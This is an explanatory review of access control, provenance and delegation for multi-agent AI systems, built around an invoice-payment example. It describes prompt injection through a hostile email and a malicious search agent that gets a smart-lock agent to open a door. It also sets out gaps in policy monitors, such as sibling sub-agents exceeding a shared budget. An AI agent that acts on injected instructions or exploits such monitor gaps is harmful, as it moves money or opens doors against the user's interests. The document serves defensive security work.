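# Provenance and security boundaries for delegated and resumed AI agent tasks

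## Agents, sessions and the places where a security boundary can lie

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as reading a file or sending an email, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Companies now give agents access to inboxes, code repositories and payment systems. A task may pass through several agents, and it may stop one day and resume on another.

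Access control, which determines who may do what on a computer system, mostly works on single requests and single logins. That suits a person at a keyboard or a program that does the same thing every time. But agents can cause harm through a series of requests that are each permitted, spread over several agents and several days. To catch this, a security engineer has to know how each agent got its authority and where the information behind each action came from. The recorded origin of an action or object is its provenance. Research on both questions is young. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that is itself a preprint, covers 71 works, 17 of which had not passed peer review. Those 17 clustered in run-time enforcement, the auditing of information flows and the monitoring of agents, the areas that matter most here.

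### How an agent works, and what outlives a run

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, handles a request. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools that the model may use. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments. If it produces a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model answers without calling a tool, and one user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

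A model's context is all the input it has at one moment, including the user's request and the text of every email the agent has opened. Codex attaches roles to messages so that a developer's instructions should weigh more than a user's, but the model still reads one sequence of text, and a stranger's sentence can affect the next action just as the user's can. Security researchers call it prompt injection when the model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction.

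Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, a preprint, write a single step of the loop as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

where $f$ is the model, $a_t$ the action at step $t$, $p$ the user's prompt, $Tr_{t-1}$ the trajectory (every earlier action with its result) and $M_t$ the memory that persists across tasks. The model draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same inputs need not lead to the same action twice.

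A session is one bounded run of the loop, and its working context disappears at the end. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a blog post that VentureBeat quoted that each new session begins "with no memory of what came before". Whatever does survive is persistent state: files, database records, checkpoints, memory entries. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, Claude can create, read, update and delete files that remain between sessions. Resumption means continuing a task in a later session from such saved state. A fuller arrangement appears in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post of April 2026. There a durable log of events sits outside the context, and if the program that runs the loop crashes, a replacement fetches the log and carries on from the last event. (Anthropic calls that log "the session", which is at odds with the commoner use of the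 word for the run itself.)

Delegation is the other way a task outgrows one context. An agent gives part of the work, and some authority to do it, to a sub-agent that starts with a clean context. According to Anthropic's September 2025 post *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The purpose is to save space in the first agent's context, but that agent then acts on conclusions whose sources it has never read.

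### The invoice task

A small office task contains all of these parts. On Friday a user asks an assistant agent to summarise the supplier invoices in an inbox and draft a payment list, and tells it not to pay anything. The assistant opens the inbox, passes the invoice emails to a finance sub-agent and asks it to extract suppliers, amounts and account numbers. The sub-agent also handles payment runs, so it holds credentials for the company's payment service. One email, apparently from a known supplier, contains a request for payment to a different bank account.

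The sub-agent returns its records, which include the new account number. The assistant drafts the list, saves a note that the list awaits approval and that one supplier's account has changed, and then stops. On Monday a new session of the assistant reads the note and the list, the user approves the payments, and the assistant passes the list to the finance sub-agent to pay.

| Party or object | Part in the task | Permissions |
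|---|---|---|
| User | Makes the request on Friday, approves payments on Monday | May authorise payments for the company |
| Assistant | Runs the task and drafts the list | May read the inbox, write the list and the note, and call the finance sub-agent; has no payment credentials |
| Finance sub-agent | Extracts invoice data on Friday, submits payments on Monday | May read what the assistant passes to it; holds payment credentials on both days |
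| Inbox | Source of the invoices | The assistant may read it; anyone outside the company may send to it |
| Changed-account email | Source of the new account number | Its sender has no authority over the task |
| Extracted records | Suppliers, amounts and account numbers | The sub-agent writes them, the assistant reads them |
| Payment list | Draft on Friday, basis of the approval on Monday | The assistant writes it; the user and the sub-agent read it |
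| Note | Carries the state of the task over the weekend | The assistant writes it and reads it back |
| Payment service | Transfers the money | Accepts any well-formed request with valid credentials |

If the supplier never sent that email, the company pays a thief even though nobody has broken into anything. The assistant had permission to read the inbox, the sub-agent had permission to pay on Monday, and the user did approve the list, but the list didn't show where the account numbers came from.

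### Principals, scope and two rules from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a computer system grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. In the invoice task, the user is a principal, and so are the two agents if the mail server and the payment service can tell them apart. A principal's scope is the resources and data it may use and the actions it may take.

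*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a preprint review of 89 sources, arranges the principals of an agent system in five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the agent that runs the task, its sub-agents, and the tools. Legitimate authority starts with the human and should only narrow as it passes down the layers.

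Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles, two of which matter most for agents. Least privilege requires every program and every user to work with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs, chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The finance sub-agent violates this principle on Friday. Its extraction job is to read some emails and return a table, but it also has payment credentials that it does not need, so a misreading could lead to a transfer.

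Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. This warning applies directly to a task that is paused over a weekend and then resumed.

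In an agent system, a policy monitor is a component outside the model that checks each proposed action and can block it. Surapani and colleagues place this check outside the model because they assume that models, though not malicious, are unreliable judges of authorisation. They therefore treat a model's choice of tool as a proposal that something else has to approve.

Working products do not always meet the 1975 standard. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex (a restricted environment for running commands) covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and outside services, have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic describes a different weakness in the first version of its hosted agents, where code that Claude generated ran in the same container as the access credentials. A prompt injection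 could therefore expose the credentials just by getting Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic moved the credentials into a vault, and when an agent uses an outside tool, a proxy now fetches them and makes the call. This is the company's account of its own product, and it includes no attack measurements. The change also protects more against credential theft than against misuse, because a finance sub-agent that can request a payment through a proxy can still pay the wrong account.

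### Identity, authority, provenance and logs

Suppose the payment service receives a request on Monday with the finance sub-agent's credentials. Those credentials establish identity (who is acting) but not authority (what that party may do, for whom and for which task). The same credentials would have worked on Friday, when the user had ruled out any payment. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished authentication (verifying an identity) from authorisation (granting access), but a service that accepts any valid credential treats authentication as authorisation.

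Provenance is separate from identity and authority. The account number in the request came from an email, passed through the sub-agent's records and ended up in the payment list. Even if the sub-agent is correctly identified and authorized to pay, the number may have come from a stranger.

Surapani and colleagues draw two graphs to separate authority from provenance. The delegation graph records who passed authority to whom, which here runs from the user through the assistant and the sub-agent to the payment service. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. The inbox appears in both because the assistant needs permission to read it and outsiders can put text in it. A monitor needs both graphs to judge a tool call soundly, the delegation graph to find what authority is available and the provenance graph to find whether the content behind the request is entitled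 to use it. A monitor that checks only the delegation graph is vulnerable to the confused deputy problem, in which a program with real authority acts for someone who has none.

A log is what some component wrote down. It might list the email, the list and the payment in the right order and with accurate times, without showing whether the account number in the payment came from the email. Wang and colleagues call the recorded items "traces" and reserve "provenance" for typed relations among them, such as one item deriving from another. Labels, which are tags on data that state how far to trust it or who may see it, are one way to carry such information along. Wang and colleagues also distinguish recorded influence from evidential support, because a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. In this example, the email influenced the payment but is poor evidence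 that the supplier changed banks.

Provenance also affects whether the email counts as an attack on the model. Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection by two conditions: the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The same words from the user would be a legitimate order. The invoice email fits the definition if the sub-agent obeys it and, say, overwrites the supplier's stored details. The money goes to the same place if the sub-agent only copies the number into its table, as the extraction job requires. But in that case the sub-agent has followed only the assistant's instructions, and a filter that looks for injected commands may find nothing wrong.

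### Four candidate boundaries

A policy monitor can only stop an action before it happens, so the natural time to check is at the tool call, which Surapani and colleagues use as their unit of analysis. It is harder to decide which events the monitor should consider in that check. A security boundary, in this sense, separates those events from the ones the monitor ignores.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey preprint, instead places boundaries at five interfaces: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, agent and agent, and the whole system and its environment. It classifies each failure by the interface where isolation first breaks. Under that scheme, the invoice failure plausibly begins between agent and tool, where text from the inbox comes in, and then spreads between agents when the sub-agent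 returns its records. This helps an engineer decide where to put a filter, but it doesn't settle how far back a check should reach. There are four obvious candidates for that limit.

The narrowest boundary surrounds a single tool call. The monitor checks the tool, its arguments and the caller's permissions, and on Monday it finds an authorised agent paying an account with a well-formed number. It misses harm that arises only from a combination of calls. Jing and colleagues observe that a single call may look harmless while the full trajectory is unsafe. Surapani and colleagues emphasise the tool call, but they list limiting the combined effect of permitted actions among the main unsolved problems.

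A boundary around one session also covers the earlier calls of the same run. If the sub-agent had tried to pay on Friday, the monitor could have connected the payment with the email that came before it. This boundary misses whatever arrives through persistent state, including text that an attacker has planted for a later session to read. By Monday the run that included the email has ended, and only a note and a number in a list remain.

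A security boundary around one agent, covering all its sessions, is practical because organisations often issue credentials agent by agent. A monitor with the finance sub-agent's full history could match Monday's payment to Friday's email. But it would have no record of the user's ban on paying or the later approval, because the user gave both to the assistant. A monitor around the assistant would have both, but no record of the payment. A boundary around one agent therefore misses harm that depends on what two agents did or knew in combination.

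The widest of the four runs around the whole task and takes in every agent and every session that worked on the user's request. Only here do the email, the extracted records, the note, the approval and the payment all come before the same check. Siu and colleagues give a formal reason for wanting so much. They define the context of a decision as

$$C_t = (p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t, E_t, S_{auth,t}, G)$$

which adds to the prompt, trajectory and memory the state of outside systems ($E_t$), the sources that are currently authenticated ($S_{auth,t}$) and a graph of permissions ($G$). The same action can be proper in one context and a violation in another, and a violation at an early step corrupts the context of every later one. Their model covers an agent that acts in strict turns, and it relies on idealised functions that identify which input caused an action. Nobody can yet read that reliably out of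 a neural network, so even a monitor with the full history of a task has to approximate.

A task boundary also takes a lot of work to maintain, because agents that may run on different machines, days apart, have to contribute to one record, and somebody has to decide where a task begins and ends. Even then, the record misses what passes from one task to another. If the finance sub-agent stored the new account number in the company's supplier register on Friday, a colleague's payment run next month could use that number with no trace of the email in the run's own history.

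## How authority should shrink when one agent hands work to another

The finance sub-agent in the invoice task can pay on Friday because its credentials are tied to the agent rather than to the job it received. It would be safer for each job to come with only the authority that job needs. Attenuation means reducing the scope of authority at a handover so that the receiver never has more than the giver. The case for attenuation goes back to a 1970s compiler.

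### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler stored in a system directory called SYSX and name a file to receive its debugging output. Because the compiler also recorded usage for Tymshare, the company had given it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX, including the billing file. A customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

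Nobody violated a permission, since customers could not write to the billing file and this customer never did. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to it, and that check succeeded, according to UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*. The compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, but its request to the operating system contained only a file name, so nothing in the request showed which authority the compiler was supposed to be using.

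The compiler is hard to patch. Its programmers wrote the output code before the directory SYSX had a name, and some users had good reasons to send output there. Blocking output to the billing file alone would leave other sensitive files exposed. Course notes from the University of Washington list a more general fix, testing every file name against the user's own permissions, but warn that the result can change between the test and the write.

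Hardy's experience convinced him that systems needed capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference to one particular object, together with the right to use it in a particular way. The customer hands the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a name. The customer cannot hand over a capability for the billing file because they don't have one. The compiler has its own, which it uses only to record usage. A capability combines designation (saying which object) with authorisation (having the right to use it), and GNU's *confused deputy*, a short reference page, traces the problem to the separation of the two.

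### The same mistake with an invoice

In the invoice task, the account number has the same role as the file name. The email's sender cannot move the company's money, but the finance sub-agent can, and it uses its own valid credentials to submit the account number the sender supplied.

Surapani and colleagues describe a more direct version, in which the invoice text contains a payment request and the assistant forwards it without the read-only limit that came with the task. They point out that agents make Hardy's problem worse. A model's decision is probabilistic and depends on its prompt, authority is spread over a user, an organisation and several agents, and the hostile request is a sentence in a document, whereas Hardy's compiler received an explicit argument.

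The attack also works without any hostile document. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026, preprint) demonstrates this in a household system where a user installs a third-party search agent. The agent's hidden instructions tell it to ask the smart-lock agent to open the front door before each search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the lock agent does, and it obeys. Ji and colleagues got the same result by planting the request in content that a benign search agent retrieved, and repeated the attack on other multi-agent frameworks. These were proofs of concept, and the paper reports no success rates.

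In the invoice case, a capability would have to name the supplier's registered account as the payee, as well as naming the payment service, to stop the sub-agent from paying the account in the email. A general right to "make payments" would still allow that payment.

### One handover, worked through

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, a preprint of August 2026 by an independent researcher, gives an exact rule for what a receiver should hold. His model, the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), treats a delegated task as an ordered chain of principals that begins with a human, and a policy monitor stores the scope of each. A scope is a set of four things, $S = (R, A, D, X)$: the permitted resources, the permitted types of action, the permitted classes of data, and the forbidden combinations of actions. At a handover the monitor takes the giver's scope and the scope that the receiver's role allows,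 and combines them:

$$S_{\text{receiver}} = (R_{\text{giver}} \cap R_{\text{role}},\; A_{\text{giver}} \cap A_{\text{role}},\; D_{\text{giver}} \cap D_{\text{role}},\; X_{\text{giver}} \cup X_{\text{role}})$$

The receiver gets only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes, but it takes on the prohibitions of both. We take the union of the prohibitions because losing one at a handover would increase authority. Suppose the assistant may also send email and the finance role covers payroll.

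| Part of the scope | Assistant on Friday | Finance role | Sub-agent after the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources ($R$) | invoice emails, payment list, note | invoice emails, supplier register, payment service | invoice emails |
| Actions ($A$) | read, write, send | read, send, pay | read, send |
| Data classes ($D$) | invoices, correspondence | invoices, payroll | invoices |
| Forbidden combinations ($X$) | read with send | read with pay | read with send, read with pay |

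The sub-agent loses the right to pay because the assistant never had it. The assistant's ban on combining reading with sending now binds the sub-agent, while the ban on combining reading with paying no longer has any effect because the sub-agent cannot pay. The monitor can combine several scopes in any order and get the same result, and no later handover can restore a right that an earlier one removed.

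The sub-agent can still send, even though extracting account numbers requires only reading. Intersection sets an upper limit on the receiver's authority, but it doesn't find the least privilege for the job. For that, APC relies on a separate statement of intent that lists the resources and actions the task needs. Whoever starts the session writes this statement in advance.

Monday is harder because the user now wants the sub-agent to pay, but the assistant between them in the chain has no right to pay, so the same intersection removes that right again. The user could add payment to the assistant's scope, but that would give payment authority to the agent that reads strangers' emails. Or the user could start a separate chain directly with the sub-agent. APC reduces the risk of the first option with an approval rule: an action whose impact score exceeds a threshold needs a single-use approval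 that covers that exact action, its parameters and the session. The assistant could then pass on a right to pay that could be used only if the user approved the particular payment.

### Budgets, and what the chain theorem covers

A set of permissions doesn't limit how much an agent does with them. An agent that may send email could send one message or ten thousand, so APC also gives each session a budget that caps delegation depth, cumulative damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, movement between domains and computing use. These six caps can fall along the chain but never rise.

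To count damage, the operator assigns each resource $r$ a score, $\mathrm{blast}(r)$, between 0 and 1. With Muruaga's default weights, the number of people and systems affected counts for 0.4, irreversibility for 0.4 and sensitivity for 0.2. In his examples a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, an external email 0.78 and a production database 0.88. If $\beta_{\max}$ is a principal's ceiling and $\beta_{\mathrm{consumed}}$ the amount already spent, the resources within its reach are

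$$BR_{\max}(p_i) = R(S(p_i)) \cap \{r : \mathrm{blast}(r) \le \beta_{\max}(p_i) - \beta_{\mathrm{consumed}}(p_i)\}$$

$BR_{\max}(p_i)$ is the set of resources in principal $p_i$'s scope whose score fits within the principal's remaining budget. By the theorem, $BR_{\max}(p_i) \subseteq BR_{\max}(p_{i-1})$ at every handover, so no agent can reach a resource that the principal before it could not.

Muruaga proves by induction that authority never grows along a delegation chain. The first agent's resources are a subset of the human's because the scope rule intersects the two. The agent's ceiling is no higher than the human's and its recorded spending is no lower, so any resource that fits within the agent's remaining budget also fits within the human's. The agent's authority covers only resources that meet both conditions, so it is a subset of the human's authority. The same argument applies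 to each later step in the chain.

The proof assumes that a child starts with its parent's spending already counted against its own ceiling. Suppose both have a ceiling of 1 and the parent has spent 0.3. The parent has 0.7 left and can no longer send an external email. A child that started from zero could send one, and could also reach the production database, even with the same scope as its parent. Anything the parent spends while the child works must also be counted against the child, or the child will end up with more left than its parent.

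The theorem compares each child with its parent, but it doesn't limit what several children can do in total. If an assistant with a ceiling of 1 has used 0.2 and starts two sub-agents with the same ceiling, each inherits the 0.2 and has 0.8 left. That is enough to send an external email, which adds 0.78. At the handover neither sub-agent can do anything that the assistant couldn't, so the theorem holds for both. But if both send an email, the total is 0.2 + 0.78 + 0.78 = 1.76, which exceeds the user's ceiling. Muruaga's suggested default, which cuts each child's ceiling to 0.7 of its parent's, only delays the problem. Each sub-agent then has 0.5 left and can edit a team document, which adds 0.40. Two such edits bring the total to exactly 1, and a third sub-agent's edit brings it to 1.4.

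So a result about a chain does not cover siblings. Whether siblings would overspend in practice depends on how the operator tracks spending. Muruaga has the infrastructure update spending before each action executes, and a single counter for the whole session would stop the second email. But the proof doesn't require a single counter, so an implementation could meet every premise and still multiply the budget by the number of sub-agents. An operator can prevent this by making all siblings draw on one account, which forces parallel agents to queue, or by dividing the remaining budget among them in advance, which wastes whatever any of them doesn't use. Scopes don't have this problem, because two subsets of the parent's resources still form a subset when combined. This gap in the proof matters because delegation in real deployments can branch and merge, as Surapani and colleagues observe.

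Muruaga tested his implementation on 99 delegation chains with depths from 2 to 8, including attempts to widen scope, exhaust budgets and act under a false identity. The monitor correctly allowed the action in 23 chains and refused it in the other 76. The same person wrote the model, the program and the tests, so the result mainly shows that the program follows the model. No proof assistant has checked the theorem, and the paper describes no test with siblings.

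### Purposes, single requests and paths

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026, preprint) ties authority to a purpose rather than to a position in a chain. Each grant specifies its holder, the purpose, the data labels the holder may carry, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to and the number of further handovers it may make. The grant also records whether anyone has revoked it. An agent can create a grant for a sub-agent only if the new purpose falls within its own, the labels, operations and destinations are subsets of its own, and fewer handovers remain. DelegateGuard refuses an excessive request instead of trimming it as APC does. On Friday, the sub-agent's purpose might be "invoices/extract" with the assistant as its only destination, so a payment would fail because both its purpose and its destination would fall outside the grant.

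Tran-Truong and colleagues tested every combination of five office workflows, three places to hide an injection, and three kinds of abuse (sending data outside, widening authority and acting after cancellation). The monitor blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. They call this a conformance check because each attack requires something that the grant plainly lacks. A study of 90 runs is more informative, because it used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, that conversed over several turns and could revise a plan after a refusal. Without the monitor, 38 of the 45 attacked runs leaked data. With the monitor, 9 leaked data, and all 45 runs without an attack completed their task.

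All nine leaks happened in a code-review workflow whose proper destination was a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor can rule out such leaks while allowing harmless messages to the same destination if it decides only by holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants. Because it ignores the content of what an agent sends, it cannot tell a harmless message from a secret one with the same attributes, so it must allow both or neither. The same is true of Monday's payment. A monitor whose only rule is that the sub-agent may pay suppliers from this list will treat the right and wrong account numbers alike.

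DelegateGuard did no better than a plain list of allowed destinations in a set of 26 attacks, most of which stayed within granted authority. Both let through the same three. In ten further cases, DelegateGuard's capabilities blocked actions that the list allowed. In five of these, an agent tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination.

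*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), a preprint from Virginia Tech, limits authority to a single request. The model proposes a tool call and declares an intent, and if the policy allows it, an engine outside the model issues a signed token for that action on that resource in that session. In the paper's banking policy, the token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. When an agent delegates a token, the child token must cover the same action and resource, have a budget no larger and an expiry time no later than the parent's, and allow fewer further handovers. This rule, like the APC theorem, compares one child with one parent. As stated, it would let an agent with a one-call token give two sub-agents one call each, unless the gateway also counts their calls against the parent's budget.

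AgentCap comes closest to checking the account number. Its policy can mark an argument, such as a payment's recipient, as protected, and the engine refuses any value for it that appears only in untrusted content. A payment to an account number taken directly from the email would fail. But Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave persistent memory to future work, and by Monday the number comes from a saved list.

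On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. Completion of tasks without attacks fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. Each figure comes from a single run, and the benchmark provides little evidence about delegation. The evidence on delegation comes from scenarios that AgentCap's developers created themselves, in which it rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session.

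Ji and colleagues, who gave the example of the search agent that opened the front door, leave each agent's scope unchanged and instead restrict how information passes between agents and tools. Their system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, which enforces fixed rules that individual users and programs cannot waive. An administrator labels every agent, tool and database, for instance by whether it is trusted or unverified and how sensitive its actions are. SEAgent then draws a graph of how information moved between them during a request and checks it for forbidden paths. One rule forbids any path, direct or through other agents, from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity. The request to unlock the door breaks this rule, so SEAgent blocks it even though the lock agent is authorized to open the door.

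No attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, while 39.14% succeeded on AgentDojo against an undefended agent. The door example is the only evidence for the confused deputy defence, because Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks between agents. They ran a multi-agent benchmark for speed and task success, but with labelling and policy enforcement switched off, so it did not measure how often the rules would block legitimate delegation. The rules might often do so in the invoice task, because another of them forbids a path from unverified outside content to a sensitive write action. A payment based on any emailed invoice follows such a path, whether the account number is right or wrong. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches, so a path that its administrator did not foresee remains open.

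### When nobody knows in advance what a sub-agent will need

All these designs require somebody to choose the right scope beforehand, but an agent is useful largely because it works out its steps as it goes. A sub-agent extracting invoice data may find that one invoice is a scanned image, which requires a text-recognition tool nobody listed. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires, and they concede that this set is often unknown in advance.

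Granting too much authority lets attacks through, and granting too little blocks legitimate work. Tran-Truong and colleagues kept their monitor fixed and varied the initial grant. Adding a single external destination for convenience let 30 of the 45 attacks through, while leaving out the operation that transmits data blocked all 45 legitimate actions. Having a model predict what authority a task will need doesn't remove the difficulty. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, an earlier system that in their test had the same model write the policies at run time. With no attacks present, Progent completed 68.04% of AgentDojo's tasks and AgentCap completed 78.35%. Progent often failed because its generated policies rejected legitimate arguments that the model hadn't anticipated. But people wrote AgentCap's policies after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, and an operator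 of a general assistant won't know the tasks in advance.

A sub-agent can instead start with almost no authority and request each right when it needs it, which Surapani and colleagues call just-in-time provisioning. This removes standing privileges and adds little delay, since AgentCap took a median of 66.9 microseconds to issue a token. Deciding whether to grant a request is harder, because it comes from a model that may just have read an attacker's text. In AgentCap, the same model also supplies the declared intent, which the engine can only compare with a list of intents that a policy author wrote earlier. Policies can also contain mistakes, such as two contradictory rules that AgentCap's policy analyser found in one test policy, which prevented any agent from ever obtaining the right to delete a customer record. In APC, narrowing is irreversible within a session, so a sub-agent that turns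 out to need more authority can't simply have its scope widened.

Another response is to ask a person. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AgentDojo, Muruaga found that APC reduced task completion by 13.9 percentage points when it refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulation supplied the approvals. Approval therefore recovered about five points, but the simulation did not test how well people decide. Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent requests tire people and lead them to grant broad, lasting permissions. SEAgent makes such permissions easy to grant. When a rule requires approval, the user can refuse, allow the action once or always allow the pattern, which adds a permanent exception to the policy.

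Surapani and colleagues suggest reserving human attention for the riskiest operations. Agents would use narrow tokens for low-risk reads, the receiving service would check medium-risk operations itself, and the user would approve payments, deletions and outside messages. The Monday payment would therefore need the user's approval. The user would need to see more than a list of suppliers and amounts, because a person who approves a payment without knowing that the account number came from an email is in much the same position as the compiler.

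## What a signed delegation record proves

On Monday the payment service deals only with the finance sub-agent, not with the user, so it can judge whose authority is behind a payment only from what arrives with the request. The usual solution is a digital signature. This is a code that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A signed delegation record is strong evidence for a narrow claim, but people tend to think it proves much more.

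### Acting as the user, or for the user

The easiest way to let an agent into a service is to give it the user's own access token, a piece of data that the service accepts in place of a password. The service then can't tell the agent from the user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693, January 2020) calls this impersonation and distinguishes it from delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and the token identifies both parties. The specification extends OAuth, the common standard for letting one application use a person's account at another.

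To make an exchange, an application sends a subject token, which represents the person, to the authorization server that issues tokens. It can add an actor token, which represents the party that will act. With the subject token alone, the result can only be impersonation. With both, the server can issue a token whose `sub` field identifies the person and whose `act` field identifies the current actor. When that actor hands the work on, the server can nest the old `act` field inside a new one. The token for Monday's payment might contain this:

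```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "exp": 1791194400,
  "sub": "user@company.example",
  "scope": "payments:submit",
  "act": {
    "sub": "finance-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The authorization server (`iss`) normally signs all of this, while the user and the agents sign nothing. The payment service can refuse a token meant for another service (`aud`), an expired token (`exp`) or a request outside the `scope`. It can also apply rules about the user and the current actor. The inner `act` field identifies the assistant as an earlier actor. Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only" and forbid services to consider them in access decisions. The payment service therefore isn't allowed to refuse the payment on the grounds that the assistant, which passed the work on, has no right to pay.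 For authority to shrink along the chain, the authorization server has to narrow the scope each time it issues a token, which the specification permits but doesn't require.

Another field, `may_act`, goes into the user's token before the exchange and identifies a party that may become the actor. The server can use it to reject any other agent. The field does not specify what the permitted party may do.

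Exchanging a token creates no close tie between the old token and the new one. If the user cancels the task and the company revokes the user's token, the sub-agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built its own way to pass revocations on. Different systems also record actors differently. McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an April proposal, that existing specifications give no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across different kinds of OAuth token.

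### Restrictions that a later holder cannot remove

A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the issuer. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes macaroons as a natural fit for delegation chains because a holder can narrow a token's scope but never widen it.

The design relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work back from the code to the key. Suppose the payment service has a secret key $K$ and issues the user a macaroon with the identifier $n$. Two handovers then produce three codes:

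$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, n), \qquad s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0, c_1), \qquad s_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_1, c_2)$$

The user receives $n$ and $s_0$. The user adds the caveat $c_1$, "total below €20,000", computes $s_1$ with $s_0$ as the key, and gives the assistant $n$, $c_1$ and $s_1$, but not $s_0$. The assistant adds $c_2$, "before 18:00 on Monday", computes $s_2$ with $s_1$ as the key, and gives the sub-agent $n$, both caveats and $s_2$. When the sub-agent submits a payment, the service starts from $K$, recomputes the codes in order and compares the last one with $s_2$. It then checks that the payment satisfies both caveats.

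The sub-agent can't remove the deadline because it would need $s_1$, which it can't work out from $s_2$. It can add a third caveat, but every caveat has to hold, so that can only reduce what the macaroon allows. The assistant still has $s_1$, so the deadline does not bind the assistant.

Unlike nested `act` fields, a chain of caveats restricts what the last holder can do. But it doesn't show who added which caveat, and anyone who copies a macaroon can use it unless a caveat ties it to a particular holder. Checking a macaroon also requires the secret key, so an outside auditor who can verify macaroons can also forge them. The protection also depends on choosing the right caveat. "Only accounts in the supplier register" would block the thief's account named in the hostile email, provided nobody had changed the register, but "Only accounts on the approved list" would let it through because it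 is on that list.

### Two proposals for agents

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a record called Human Delegation Provenance for tasks that pass through several agents. When a person authorises a task, an issuer acting for them records and signs the person's identity, their request, and the tools and data they declared the agents may use. At each handover, an agent submits an entry with its name, the time and a summary of how it interpreted the task. The issuer signs this entry together with the first signature and all earlier entries. Changing an entry in the middle invalidates every signature after it, but someone can delete entries from the end without detection.

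The April paper had agents verify this record before they acted. The current specification, *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 6 October 2026), forbids services from using the record to grant or refuse anything. A reviewer, Alan Karp, had objected that a second access-control mechanism alongside the system's own gives attackers another way in. HDP is now a record for auditors, who can compare the person's request with each agent's interpretation of it to find where the task departed from the request. The April paper also presented HDP as a way to detect injected actions in a later audit, but Dalugoda now acknowledges that it neither detects nor prevents prompt injection.

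*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes Agent Delegation Receipts, which the user signs. The operator (the company that runs the agent) must first show the user the agent's instructions and a proposed scope, prohibitions and time limit. The agent may begin only after the user signs with their private key and an append-only log adds a timestamp. The receipt contains a hash of the instructions, a fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, so the operator can't rewrite them later without detection.

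The May 2026 version of the draft lists up to 14 checks for the agent to run before each action. They include whether the user has revoked the receipt, whether the action is within scope, and whether the operator's instructions still match the hash. If an agent delegates, the sub-agent's receipt must have a strictly smaller scope than its parent's. Because the agent runs the checks, an implementer would have to put them in code that the model can't influence.

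| Record | Who signs | What the signature covers | When | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged OAuth token | Authorization server | The person, the actors, the scope and the expiry time | At each exchange | The service enforces scope, expiry and rules about the current actor |
| Macaroon | The issuing service computes the first code and each holder can extend it | The identifier and all caveats | At issue and with each new caveat | The service enforces every caveat |
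| Human Delegation Provenance | The issuer | The request and declared scope, then each recorded handover | At authorisation and at each recorded handover | None |
| Delegation receipt | The user | Scope, prohibitions, time limit and hash of the instructions | Before the agent starts | A verifier checks it before each action |

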